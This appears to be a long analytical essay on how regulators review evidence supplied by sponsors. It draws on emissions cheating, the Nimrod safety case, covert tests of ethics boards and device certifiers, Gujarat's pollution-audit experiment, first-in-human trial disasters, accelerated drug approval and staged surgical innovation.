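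In 1998, seven truck engine makers settled US charges that their software cut pollution controls at highway speeds. Even after that, regulators continued to approve cars on the basis of laboratory tests.

The European Union added real-driving tests for new models in September 2017. A driver takes the car through towns and along country roads and a motorway for 90 to 120 minutes, with an analyser attached to the exhaust. Traffic and weather vary, so the maker can't predict the exact test conditions. The laboratory limit was 80 mg of nitrogen oxides per kilometre, but the rules at first let cars emit 2.1 times as much on the road, or 168 mg. In 2020 the allowance for new models fell to 1.43 times the limit, or about 114 mg, with the excess meant to cover measurement error. The tests still exclude extreme temperatures and altitudes, so a maker could neglect emissions in those conditions. Even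 so, makers have far less room to cheat than they did with a single 20-minute laboratory sequence, and roadside measurements have found much lower emissions from diesels approved under the new rules.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. Investigators concluded that fuel had probably escaped and touched a very hot air duct. The safety case that the manufacturer, BAE Systems, worked on with the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005 should have identified this danger.

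A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It lists what could go wrong, gives the estimated likelihood and severity of each hazard, and explains what keeps it under control. A safety case, unlike a checklist, can cover hazards that no rule anticipates, which is one reason people have proposed safety cases for training advanced AI.

The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), he wrote that the people working on the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and treated the work as paperwork to confirm this. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, but gave the ministry the impression that it had finished. Ministry staff did not read BAE's reports carefully. The independent adviser, QinetiQ,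 approved the work although its representative had not read the reports.

Thirty years of flying is limited evidence that an aircraft is safe. If a fleet has flown 300,000 hours without a particular kind of fire, a standard statistical rule lets us be 95% confident only that such fires happen, on average, less than three times in 300,000 hours, or once in 100,000. Aviation authorities normally want catastrophic failures of an airliner to be rarer than once in a billion hours. The record is even less informative if the aircraft has changed. Engineers added a cooling system to the Nimrod in 1979 and permanent refuelling equipment in 1989, and both contributed to the danger.

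Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases", so that authors would start with what might go wrong. The new documents would be short, easy to understand and proportionate to the danger, and they would be written by people who knew the aircraft instead of consultants assembling old documents. He also recommended an independent authority for military airworthiness, which the ministry set up in 2010.

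Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. She wanted engineers to begin by trying to show how the system could cause an accident.

Defenders of safety cases, such as the computer scientist John Rushby, reply that every approval rests on an argument. When a maker follows a standard, the people who wrote the standard had an argument in mind but did not write it down, and nobody checks whether it fits the new product. Writing the argument down at least lets critics challenge it. Rushby and Robin Bloomfield have since proposed that people who write safety cases search for reasons their argument might be wrong and record how they dealt with each one. Defenders can also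 point out that the Nimrod safety case failed largely because people did not do the work or read the results, which would ruin any method.

The 737 MAX gives some support to defenders of safety cases, since checking compliance with rules did not catch the problem there. But they concede a good deal when they reply to Nimrod that a safety case works only if a sceptical and competent person reads it. The reviewer then has to supply that person, and a maker that wants approval has little reason to help. Nobody has run a controlled comparison of safety cases and conventional certification, so the dispute rests mostly on individual accidents and engineers' judgement.

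### Matching the check to the fault

These failures needed different checks. The trouble with MCAS began only when a sensor failed, so unannounced test flights would probably not have exposed the danger. A late change calls for a rule that reopens the safety assessment whenever an important figure changes, as the 0.6-degree limit did. Such a rule takes few resources, but it depends on the maker to report the change. At Volkswagen, someone had to measure the cars in conditions the company didn't control, because the test results were accurate for a car on rollers and a closer reading of them would have achieved nothing.

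The Nimrod's reviewers could have found the unfinished work in documents they already had, without a new measurement or a report of a late change. They needed a reader who would get credit for finding a mistake, and hiring an outside company did not guarantee one.

A greater chance of being caught and penalized might have deterred Volkswagen, which had deliberately programmed its cars to cheat. It would not have given the people who already believed the Nimrod was safe the same reason to fear an inspection, because they did not think there was anything to find.

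## What covert tests and field experiments on reviewers show

Some investigators have tested American ethics committees and European device certifiers by sending them applications that ought to fail. In Gujarat, India, economists changed who chose and paid the auditors of polluting factories, then had other engineers repeat the auditors' measurements.

### The invented surgical gel

In 2008 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, set out to test the country's commercial IRBs. Its investigators invented Adhesiabloc, a gel for surgeons to leave in a woman's abdomen after an operation. The gel matched several of the FDA's examples of "significant risk" devices. The investigators also made up a company with a mailbox for an address, and forged a CV and a medical licence for its researcher. They then asked three IRBs for permission to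 test the gel on people. Kutz (2009) reported the results to a House subcommittee in *Human Subjects Research*.

Coast IRB, of Colorado Springs, asked for a consent form that a fifth-grader could read and then approved the trial unanimously. Its minutes describe the gel as "probably very safe". The protocol mentioned animal studies, but Coast never asked to see them. The investigators had told Coast that the FDA had cleared the gel for sale, and Coast took this as proof that the gel needed no further risk assessment. A search of the FDA's public database would have shown no such clearance. The same lie kept the FDA out of the decision, because a company normally needs the agency's permission before testing a significant-risk device on people.

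The other two boards requested material the investigators could not supply. One asked for the animal results, and its manager worried that the gel could cause infection or sepsis. The other asked for the diagram on which the surgeon would record his incisions. One of its members, who said he had reviewed protocols there for 15 years, called the trial the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board", and the board voted unanimously to reject it.

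Coast's chief executive, Daniel Dueber, told the subcommittee that the investigators had lied to his board and that Coast was the victim of a fraud. That was true, but the other boards received the same protocol from the same nonexistent company and did not approve it. The FDA sent Coast a warning letter in April 2009, and Coast closed soon afterwards.

The two boards that refused the application did not detect the fraud either, and none of the three questioned the CV or the licence. The two refused because their reviewers thought the evidence for the gel was too weak, and the investigators gave up because they lacked the expertise to invent better evidence. A company with a dangerous product and a competent scientist might have replied with convincing animal data. The test therefore did not show that any of the boards could detect a false application, although two recognised a poor one.

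### The invented ethics committee

The investigators also created their own IRB, with fictitious officials and another mailbox, and advertised "Fast Approval!" online and in newspapers. A real company asked it to approve a new clinic for a trial involving invasive surgery, and five others inquired. The trial was privately funded and involved no FDA-regulated product, so the fake board could legally have approved it without registering with any federal agency.

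They registered it anyway with the Department of Health and Human Services, which listed it in a public directory. Their fake device company then named it as the reviewer in an application for an assurance, a declaration researchers must file before receiving federal money for studies on people. The department approved the application. According to Kutz, the department had three employees to handle about 300 registrations and 300 assurance applications a month, or roughly ten a day per employee. Officials said they did not check whether the information was true, and would not think checking worthwhile even with more staff.

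They expected to catch a false applicant later, when it applied for a grant. But the fake company got its assurance number by submitting a form that nobody verified, and it put the number on its website. Representatives of one of the boards that refused the gel said the number had made the company seem more credible.

### The fake hip and the fruit netting

In October 2012 the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* published a similar test of notified bodies. Their reporters invented an all-metal artificial hip, closely based on one that had been recalled around the world, and presented it to 14 notified bodies in five countries. According to Medical Xpress' *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (2012), the reporters stated in their file that tests had found potentially toxic levels of metal ions in the body. A certifier could therefore have rejected the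 hip just by reading the file, without detecting any deception.

Notified bodies in Slovakia and the Czech Republic accepted the design, though Newcastle University's *Telegraph reports on undercover investigation* describes both approvals as provisional. An official at ITC, the Czech body, told the reporters that ITC was on the manufacturer's side, not the patients'. EVPU, in Slovakia, offered to "cross the line" by advising the company whose product it was assessing. Only a few of the 14 notified bodies said they would insist on a clinical study, and one in Hungary said its clients rarely, if ever, failed. Certificates cost from €2,750 to €50,000, and the notified bodies competed on speed and success rates as well as price.

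ITC said that it complied with the law, and EVPU declined to comment. SGS, another certifier, said its technical review would have found the fault and refused the certificate, according to Fierce Biotech's *EU notified bodies accused of improperly competing for device business*. SGS may have been right, because the reporters were asking most of these companies for a quotation, and salespeople may promise more than the engineers would deliver. Mesh Medical Device News Desk's *Deborah Cohen, BMJ investigator* says that only four of the 14 raised concerns, but not all of the other ten had carried out an assessment. This is stronger evidence of how certifiers sought business than of how many would have certified the hip.

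The Dutch journalist Jet Schouten, working for the broadcaster AVROTROS, offered certifiers the netting from a bag of mandarin oranges as a mesh for surgeons to implant in women with pelvic prolapse. She got encouraging replies but no certificate. Her work led to the Implant Files, an international investigation of medical devices published in 2018.

### Choosing the most lenient reviewer

One approval from three IRBs is very weak evidence of how often such boards approve dangerous research. Even if the GAO had picked the three at random, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from 1% to 91%. In fact, the investigators searched online and chose boards whose initial paperwork looked light. This is a poor way to estimate an average, but it is realistic, because a dishonest sponsor would also look for light paperwork.

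A sponsor needs only one approval. If each of 14 reviewers independently has a 10% chance of approving a bad application, the chance that at least one will approve it is 77%. Strict reviewers therefore give little protection when a sponsor can take a rejected application to another reviewer without disclosing the rejection. The FDA considered requiring sponsors to tell an IRB about earlier reviews by other boards, but dropped the idea in 2006 because it doubted that sponsors often shopped around for approval.

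In response, national authorities and the European Commission began inspecting notified bodies jointly in 2013. The 2017 regulation on medical devices, which took effect in 2021, made every notified body reapply for authorisation. A manufacturer must now disclose any earlier refusal or withdrawn application for the same assessment, and a notified body must tell the others when a manufacturer withdraws. For the riskiest implants, a panel of outside experts can also examine the notified body's assessment of the clinical evidence. The final law still relies on notified bodies, although Prescrire, a French medical journal, had objected to this in the Commission's original proposal, arguing that their conflicts of interest made them unfit for the work.

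### Gujarat's pollution auditors

The covert tests suggest that certifiers compete to please their clients, but can't show how much this distorts the evidence, because every notified body tested worked under the same arrangement. Measuring the effect requires changing the arrangement for some reviewers and not others. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues did this with a state pollution regulator in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

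Since 1996, factories in Gujarat with a high potential for pollution have had to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid a private auditor, who was supposed to visit in three seasons and measure pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases. An auditor could not serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose its licence for a false report. Despite these rules, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements, because plants paid about $480 for an audit on average, while visiting a typical textile plant and analysing the samples properly cost about $800.

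The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. For 240 plants nothing changed. For the other 233, the researchers altered the audit in four ways during 2009 and 2010:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditor from a central fund, at a fixed rate of about $900.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced back-checks of 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
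- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate about $700.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also back-checked plants that had hired their own auditors, without warning those auditors that they might. The approximate results for all pollutants were:

| Share of readings within the legal limit | Plant chose and paid the auditor | Auditor assigned, centrally paid and back-checked |
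|---|---|---|
| Reported by the auditor | 85% | 67% |
| Found in the back-check | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. The readings for airborne particles show how auditors had been misreporting. Auditors hired by the plants placed 73% of these readings just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it. Only 19% of the back-checks fell in that range, and 59% were over the limit. An auditor can record a reading just under the limit without visiting the chimney, and it attracts no penalty and less suspicion than a very clean one.

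The difference between audit and back-check results nearly disappeared at plants with assigned auditors, even though they, like the other plants, knew the date of the audit but not of the back-check. This suggests that the difference at the other plants did not arise mainly because they ran their filters only for the audit, which would have made honest auditors look dishonest.

Better auditors don't seem to explain the result either. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both arrangements at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two arrangements and found that they were 18 percentage points less likely to show a reading within the limit at plants to which the firm had been assigned. A similar comparison that also used the back-checks found a difference in the same direction, but the estimate was too imprecise to be conclusive.

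About 30% of plants filed no audit in a given year, and the dirtiest may have been the least likely to file. Adjusting for the kinds of plants that filed reduces the estimated fall in false reports from 23 percentage points to 19. Among plants whose audit arrangement was unchanged, the researchers also favoured those whose auditors worked under both arrangements when choosing which to back-check, so the 29-point gap may not hold exactly for the whole market.

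### The effect on pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers found that pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with assigned auditors than at the other group of plants. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, the economists' own research network, gives the reduction as 28%. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution.

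The dirtiest plants cut their pollution, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity in more than 70% of cases when a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% when it was less than one and a half times the limit, so a plant slightly over the limit was unlikely to face either threat even if its audit was honest.

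The size of the effect is less certain than the change in reporting. Several plants in the control group had extremely high readings, and capping the most extreme values lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The researchers thought the high readings were real because those plants had long records of violations. They tentatively valued the benefits at $7,300 per plant, against costs of $1,300.

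### Which part of the package mattered

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together and had too few plants to test each one separately. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the effect came from assigning the auditors, paying them centrally, raising their fees or checking their work.

The parts probably depend on one another. If a plant chooses its auditor, a reputation for leniency still brings the auditor business, even when a central fund pays the fee. An assigned auditor whose fee doesn't cover the laboratory work may still invent the readings. One who is paid more but never checked can invent them and keep the extra money, or take a bribe from the plant.

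The timing offers some evidence that the bonus had an effect. Reported pollution at plants with assigned auditors had been falling through the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. Back-checks may also have had a separate effect, since auditors working for the plants that hired them reported more accurately if an engineer had recently back-checked one of their clients. But the researchers did not randomise either comparison, so something else may have changed at the same time.

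In 2015 Gujarat began using software to assign auditors at random, with plants paying a fixed fee. 3ie, which helped fund the study, says the state cited it in its revised scheme. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national rules that also call for random assignment. But the rules leave audit fees to later guidelines, and one clause still lists audits that a project's owner assigns. If owners can use that clause to choose their auditors, or if the fees are too low, the national scheme could lose much of what worked in Gujarat.

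Other review bodies could copy random assignment and central payment more easily than back-checks. Another engineer can measure a chimney again ten days later, and a laboratory can retest a sample of implants, but repeating a trial of 3,000 patients is expensive. An auditor can also understand a textile plant in a day, while an assessor may need months to understand an airliner. For such complicated work, Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year.

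An ethics committee's judgement can't be checked against a physical measurement, but a regulator could send some of the same files to a second board, or plant a false application among the real ones. The GAO's test was a one-off use of a false application. If a regulator regularly sent false applications to a random sample of boards, it could estimate how often boards fail, and every board would have a reason to treat the next file as a possible test.

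### Telling readers who paid

Disclosure is a much cheaper safeguard. The sponsor still pays for the evidence and controls it, but readers know this and can allow for it. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues tested how doctors use this information. They sent summaries of trials of three imaginary drugs to 503 American specialists in internal medicine, and 269 replied. The researchers randomly varied how well designed each trial was and whether its summary said the funder was a drug company, said it was the US government's National Institutes of Health (NIH), or didn't mention funding.

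The doctors could tell good trials from bad ones and were more willing to prescribe drugs tested in the good ones. But they also marked down trials that a company had paid for. The odds that they would be willing to prescribe a drug were about half as high after a company-funded trial as after an identical NIH-funded one. For example, if 50% were willing to prescribe the drug after the NIH-funded trial, about 34% would be after the company-funded one.

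Some suspicion of company-funded trials is reasonable, since companies have often left failed trials out of the journals. But the doctors discounted strong and weak trials by about the same amount, so disclosing the funding gave companies no extra reason to run careful trials. The drugs were also imaginary, and the doctors might weigh funding differently when treating a patient.

Disclosure helps a review body even less, because the body already knows that the sponsor paid for nearly everything it reads. In Gujarat, everyone knew that the plants paid the auditors. The regulator considered the audits unreliable and hardly used them, so they didn't mislead it, but it still lacked the information it needed. Auditors hired by the plants reported that 93% of plants were within the limit for airborne particles, while back-checks found that 41% were, so at most 44% of the reports of compliance were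 true. A regulator who knew this could distrust the reports as a group, but would still have had to measure emissions at the plants to find out which ones were breaking the law.

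## What the record of staged approval shows

A review body that can't be sure of the sponsor's evidence can still limit how many people a mistaken approval would harm. In staged review, it lets a few people use the product, examines what happens to them, and only then allows wider use. Drug developers work this way early on, when the first volunteers take small doses before others take larger ones, and again later, when a company may sell some drugs while it is still running the trials that should show whether they work.

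Suppose a new drug seriously injures half of the people who take it, and the injury shows immediately. If six volunteers take it together, three will be injured on average. If they take it one at a time and the doctors stop at the first injury, at most one will be. But a trial this small can miss a less common danger. A drug that injures one person in ten has a 53% chance of injuring none of the six volunteers.

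### TGN1412 in London

On 13 March 2006, eight healthy men took part in the first human trial of TGN1412, at a private research unit in Northwick Park Hospital, London. Six received the drug and two a placebo. Staff started the infusions about ten minutes apart. The first reactions came about an hour later, when nearly all the men had been given their infusions. The two men on placebo stayed well. All six on the drug suffered multiple organ failure, and some lost fingers and toes, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Duff reports on clinical trial safety* (2006).

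An ethics committee and Britain's drug regulator, the MHRA, had approved the trial. The dose was 0.1 mg per kilogram of body weight, 1/500 of the dose monkeys had tolerated. Scientists later calculated that even this dose would have occupied about 90% of the drug's targets on the men's immune cells. There had been some warning, as the monkeys had released low levels of cytokines, the signalling proteins behind the men's reaction, according to the review *TGN1412*. The review also says that too little testing had been done on human cells.

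The trial's stages protected the three later groups, who were due to receive higher doses. But in the first stage, six men received the drug before anyone had seen its effect on one. The MHRA concluded that the trial had followed the regulations apart from "minor discrepancies", according to PharmaTimes' *MHRA verdict on TGN1412 trial finds faults* (2006). Joe Collier, a professor of medicines policy, thought the agency was protecting itself. He said in *Inquiry into adverse events in trial blames drug, not study design* that fewer men might have been badly hurt if the unit had dosed them one at a time. Both could be right, since a trial can follow the regulations and still have a dangerous design.

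The government appointed an expert group under Gordon Duff, a professor of molecular medicine. For trials of this kind, the group recommended giving the first dose to one person and waiting long enough for any reaction to develop before treating anyone else, according to CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*. It also favoured basing the starting dose on an estimate of the smallest amount likely to have any effect in people, rather than on the largest amount that animals had tolerated. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) issued its first guideline on such trials in 2007. A Russian company later retested the antibody, starting at a thousandth of the London dose, and saw no such reaction.

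### BIA 10-2474 in Rennes

In January 2016 a volunteer died in Rennes, France, after taking BIA 10-2474, a drug that the Portuguese company Bial was developing mainly for nerve pain. The drug blocks FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down one of the body's own cannabis-like substances. The French medicines agency, ANSM, had authorised the trial after an ethics committee in Brest gave its opinion. After the death, ANSM appointed outside experts to explain the accident. ANSM's *Report by the Temporary Specialist Scientific Committee* (2016) gives their findings, but the experts did not judge whether the agency should have authorised the trial.

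The clinic, Biotrial, began with single doses that rose from 0.25 mg to 100 mg over eight groups. In each group, one volunteer took the drug and another a placebo before the remaining six took anything. Nobody was seriously harmed. New groups then took the drug daily for ten days, at 2.5, 5, 10, 20 and finally 50 mg. Biotrial dropped the precaution for these groups and dosed everyone in each group at the same time.

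On the evening of 10 January, after his fifth dose of 50 mg, one of the six men on the drug went to hospital seriously ill. At eight the next morning, before his brain scan results were known, Biotrial gave the other five their sixth dose. The man in hospital died, and four of the other five developed neurological symptoms. Two of those four still had trouble with coordination and memory when they left hospital. The protocol required the trial to stop only if four volunteers in a group reacted severely. It is unclear how much damage the sixth dose did, because the men had already taken five. France's social affairs inspectorate later criticised Biotrial for giving the sixth dose without first finding out how the sick man was, and for reporting the accident late.

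A bigger mistake was that Biotrial raised the dose without using what it had learned from earlier groups. Although the trial was staged, each new dose went ahead before anyone had fully examined the results of the last one. Animal tests had suggested that people would need 10 to 40 mg to block the enzyme completely. In the volunteers, about 5 mg was nearly enough, so a 50 mg dose could block little more of the enzyme and was more likely to affect other parts of the brain. Nobody revised the planned doses. At 20 mg, the amount of drug in the blood had also begun to rise faster than the dose, but when Biotrial started the 50 mg group, its latest blood measurements were from the 10 mg group.

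Reviewers had also received a poor account of how well the drug might relieve pain. The investigator brochure summarised laboratory and animal work in 63 pages, fewer than two of which covered pain relief. One chart was supposed to compare BIA 10-2474 with gabapentin, an existing drug, but the bar for gabapentin was missing. In the original mouse experiment, gabapentin had reduced signs of pain by 76%, compared with 41% for the highest dose of BIA 10-2474.

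ANSM's experts found nothing in the animal data that should have ruled out a human trial. A later review, *Enhancing anandamide signalling through fatty acid amide hydrolase inhibition*, notes that animals had shown unsteadiness and weakness even below toxic doses. But other drugs that block FAAH had not caused brain damage like that seen in the trial, and regulators eventually concluded that the harm was specific to this drug, according to *Targeting the Endocannabinoid System in the Treatment of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder*. A careful reader of the file could have questioned whether the drug was worth testing, but probably could not have predicted the brain damage.

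### The rules since 2018

After Rennes, the European Medicines Agency revised its advice. Under its *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017), in force since February 2018, sponsors should set a maximum exposure in advance, taking into account the point beyond which a higher dose can have no further useful effect. Exposure in healthy volunteers should generally not exceed the range in which the drug has its intended effect. If the amount of drug in the blood rises faster than the dose, sponsors should consider smaller dose increases. They must seek approval for any change the protocol does not already allow.

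The guideline also recommends giving a new drug to one volunteer first, and its stopping rule is much stricter than the one in Rennes. A single serious reaction should halt dosing if the drug might have caused it. The people running the trial must still judge whether the drug might be the cause, and Biotrial did not at first think that its drug had made the man ill. A rule that stopped dosing after any unexplained emergency would remove the need for that judgement but would cause some needless pauses.

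Dosing one person first also takes time. In Rennes the harm appeared on the fifth day, so waiting 24 hours would not have revealed it. A lead volunteer would have had to take at least five daily doses before the others started. If one volunteer had completed the full ten-day course first at each of the six planned doses, the trial would have taken about two months longer. That is short for a development programme that lasts years, but the sponsor bears the delay for the volunteers' benefit.

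### Who can stop a trial

Many larger trials have an independent data monitoring committee of a few doctors and at least one statistician who have no other part in the trial. During the trial, the patients and their doctors usually don't know who is taking the drug, but the committee can compare the groups. It meets at intervals and recommends that the sponsor continue, change or stop the trial.

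Testing for benefit five times at the usual 5% level gives a useless drug about a 14% chance of passing at least once, so trials set much stricter thresholds for stopping early for benefit. Committees generally act on weaker evidence when a drug seems to be killing people.

In 1989, one such committee exposed a mistake in ordinary medical practice. Doctors were giving encainide and flecainide to heart attack survivors because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats that often preceded sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, paid for by the US government, compared the drugs with a placebo, and its monitoring board recommended stopping them. After ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

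The US government had no drug to sell, which made the board's advice easier to accept. In a commercial trial, the sponsor usually appoints and pays the committee, and can reject its recommendation. Many small early trials have no independent committee, so the sponsor and the clinic's doctors decide whether to raise the dose.

### Selling before the proof

The heart drugs show the risk of relying on surrogate endpoints, since they improved the measurement but killed some patients. But a trial that measures a surrogate can finish years before one that waits for deaths. In 1992, under pressure from people with AIDS, the FDA created accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious illness if the drug changes a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to find out whether the drug has that benefit.

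Most accelerated approvals are for cancer drugs, which often qualify by shrinking tumours. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff's *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (2024) covers 46 approvals granted between 2013 and 2017, each for one drug in one use. After more than five years, trials had shown in 20 cases (43%) that the drug lengthened life or improved its quality. In 19 cases they had not, and in the other 7 there were no results yet. The trials for those 7 were still running a median of 6.3 years after approval, according to AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024).

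The FDA had still converted 29 of the 46 to regular approval, so at least 9 approvals became permanent without evidence that the drug lengthened or improved patients' lives. Many confirmatory trials had measured another surrogate. In a larger set of 48 conversions, 29 rested on surrogates, according to Maestro Database's *Clinical benefit and regulatory outcomes of cancer drugs receiving accelerated approval* (2024). A company could therefore pass the second stage without showing that its drug helped patients live longer or better.

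The 19 failures do not prove that the drugs were useless. Patients in a comparison group often switch to the new drug when their cancer gets worse, which can hide a gain in survival. Healio's *‘Substantial uncertainty’ about clinical value of most accelerated approval cancer drugs* (2024) adds that Liu and colleagues counted only confirmatory trials and might have missed benefits found in other large studies.

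The speed of withdrawal is also hard to judge. For failed drugs approved in 2013, the FDA or the company took 9.9 years to end the approval, compared with 3.6 years for those approved in 2017. Some of this improvement probably reflects shorter follow-up, because a ten-year delay for a drug approved in 2017 could not have been observed by 2024. The time successful drugs took to win regular approval rose from 1.6 years to 3.6, which shorter follow-up cannot explain.

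### Aducanumab

Aducanumab, which Biogen sold as Aduhelm, removes amyloid from the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Biogen tested it in two identically designed trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, each with about 1,640 patients. In March 2019 the company stopped both after an independent monitoring committee's interim analysis indicated that they were unlikely to succeed.

Seven months later, Biogen reported different results from a fuller set of data. In EMERGE, patients on the high dose had declined 22% more slowly than those on placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. In ENGAGE, high-dose patients had declined 2% faster than those on placebo. Biogen argued that too few patients in ENGAGE had received the full dose for long enough. This explanation was possible, but Biogen had developed it after seeing the results, and an FDA statistician did not accept it.

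In November 2020 the FDA asked its outside advisers whether EMERGE alone was strong evidence that aducanumab worked. One said yes, eight said no and two were uncertain. When asked whether it could serve as the main evidence for approval, ten said no and one was uncertain. The FDA approved the drug anyway the following June. It used accelerated approval, a route it had not asked the advisers to vote on, with the reduction in amyloid as the surrogate. Three advisers resigned, including Aaron Kesselheim, who later co-wrote the study of cancer drugs.

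This was a strange use of a surrogate. The FDA normally relies on one because patients' outcomes are not yet known, but two large trials had already measured the outcome directly, with conflicting results. The drug removed amyloid in both. About 35% of patients on the high dose also developed swelling in the brain, usually without symptoms. The FDA gave Biogen until 2030 to complete another trial.

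In December 2022, staff of two committees of the House of Representatives reported that the FDA and Biogen had held at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges in a year, many of them poorly documented. The FDA had considered regular approval for nine months, then switched to the accelerated route and approved the drug about three weeks later. Close contact with a sponsor can help a reviewer understand difficult data, but the staff found that Biogen had also helped the FDA write the briefing document for its advisers, who were supposed to provide an independent view.

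Medicare, which insures most older Americans, did more than the regulator to limit the damage. Biogen initially charged $56,000 a year for aducanumab. In April 2022 Medicare agreed to pay only for patients enrolled in trials, and few people ever took the drug. Biogen announced in January 2024 that, for commercial reasons, it would stop selling aducanumab and end the confirmatory trial. The drug left the market without anyone learning whether it worked. Two later antibodies that remove amyloid did slow decline modestly in large trials, so amyloid removal may have been a better surrogate than aducanumab's critics thought.

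### The powers Congress added

Congress changed accelerated approval in the same month as the House report. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves the drug. Companies must report on the trial's progress every six months, and they break the law if they fail to pursue the trial diligently. The agency also has a quicker procedure for withdrawing approval (Medical Xpress, 2024).

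Under the old procedure, a company could delay a drug's withdrawal for years. The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. A confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019, and the agency's drug centre proposed withdrawal in 2020, but the manufacturer contested the proposal and Makena stayed on sale until April 2023. Requiring the trial to start early may help even more than faster withdrawal, since patients have little reason to risk getting a placebo once their doctor can prescribe the drug. But the law does not require the trial to measure survival or quality of life, so a company may still be able to use one surrogate measure to confirm another.

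### The case for early access

If the FDA had waited for proof of longer survival before approving imatinib, a drug for chronic myeloid leukaemia, many patients would have died of a treatable disease. Instead, it granted the drug accelerated approval in 2001, after less than three months' review, because imatinib had cleared cancerous cells from patients' blood and bone marrow. In the main trial that followed, about 83% of those who started on imatinib were alive ten years later.

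Even the record of cancer drugs can support early access. Of the 39 approvals with results, 20 showed a benefit, so a patient offered one of these drugs had a roughly even chance that it would later be shown to help. Someone with a year to live can't wait 3.6 years for the results, and may reasonably accept those odds if the side effects are bearable. The argument is weaker when the disease progresses slowly, good treatments exist, or the company has little intention of finishing the trial.

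The case for staged approval is even stronger for diseases so rare that no ordinary trial is possible. In February 2025, doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, with a gene-editing therapy made for his own mutation. He had a liver disorder that kills about half of infants with the severe form. The doctors began with a low dose and increased it after checking how he responded. He could then eat more protein and needed less medicine, but it is too early to know how long the benefit will last.

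That November, Makary and Prasad proposed a "plausible mechanism" pathway for such treatments, and the FDA published draft guidance in February 2026. The sponsor would have to identify the biological cause of the disease, show that the therapy had corrected it, and compare how patients fared with the known course of the disease. After success in several patients, the FDA could approve the method for making related therapies without requiring a separate trial of each one. Bunnik and colleagues describe a similar idea for organs grown from a patient's own cells, in which a regulator would approve the production process.

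Comparing treated patients with untreated ones is convincing when untreated patients almost always deteriorate and treated ones clearly improve. It is much less convincing when the illness varies, because a few good results could be luck. Doctors also cannot reverse an edit to a patient's DNA if a problem appears years later, so the FDA would require long-term monitoring, which can protect later patients but comes too late for the first ones.

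### Stages for new operations

A surgeon usually needs no marketing approval for a new operation, although an implant used in it may. In 2009 Peter McCulloch and other surgeons and researchers proposed a set of stages in *The Lancet*, called IDEAL after their initials:

| Stage | Typical number of patients | What surgeons should do |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | One or a few | Report every first use, including failures |
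| Development | Up to a few dozen | Record each change in technique and all results |
| Exploration | Often hundreds, at several hospitals | Agree on the technique and measure how surgeons improve with practice |
| Assessment | Usually hundreds | Compare it with standard treatment, if possible in a randomised trial |
| Long-term study | Everyone who has the operation | Track late and rare complications in a register |

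The stages suit surgery because a technique changes as surgeons learn it, and a randomised trial held too early would test a version they soon abandon. But IDEAL is voluntary, and surgeons need no one's permission to move from one stage to the next. It also depends on honest reports. Macchiarini published an account of his first synthetic windpipe, but it hid how badly the patient was doing.

Skipping the randomised trial can be dangerous even when everyone is honest. Surgeons widely adopted keyhole surgery for early cervical cancer because patients recovered faster. In 2018 a trial led by Pedro Ramirez found that 93.8% of patients were alive three years after keyhole surgery, compared with 99.0% after open surgery. The trial's monitoring committee had stopped recruitment early. An individual surgeon could hardly have noticed the difference, which was about one extra death for every 19 patients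 over three years.

### When stages limit harm

Stages work best when harm appears before the next group is exposed. A one-day pause would have been long enough to reveal the harm from TGN1412 but not from BIA 10-2474, and the harm from keyhole cancer surgery took years of follow-up to detect. When harm is slow to appear, a review body has to lengthen the stage or keep the next one small.

The harm must also be reversible, or at least stop growing when use stops. A company can withdraw a tablet, and an AI developer can switch off a model it hosts, but a surgeon can't easily remove an artificial windpipe. If a product can't be withdrawn, the evidence has to be stronger before the first use, because halting later uses won't help the people who already have it.

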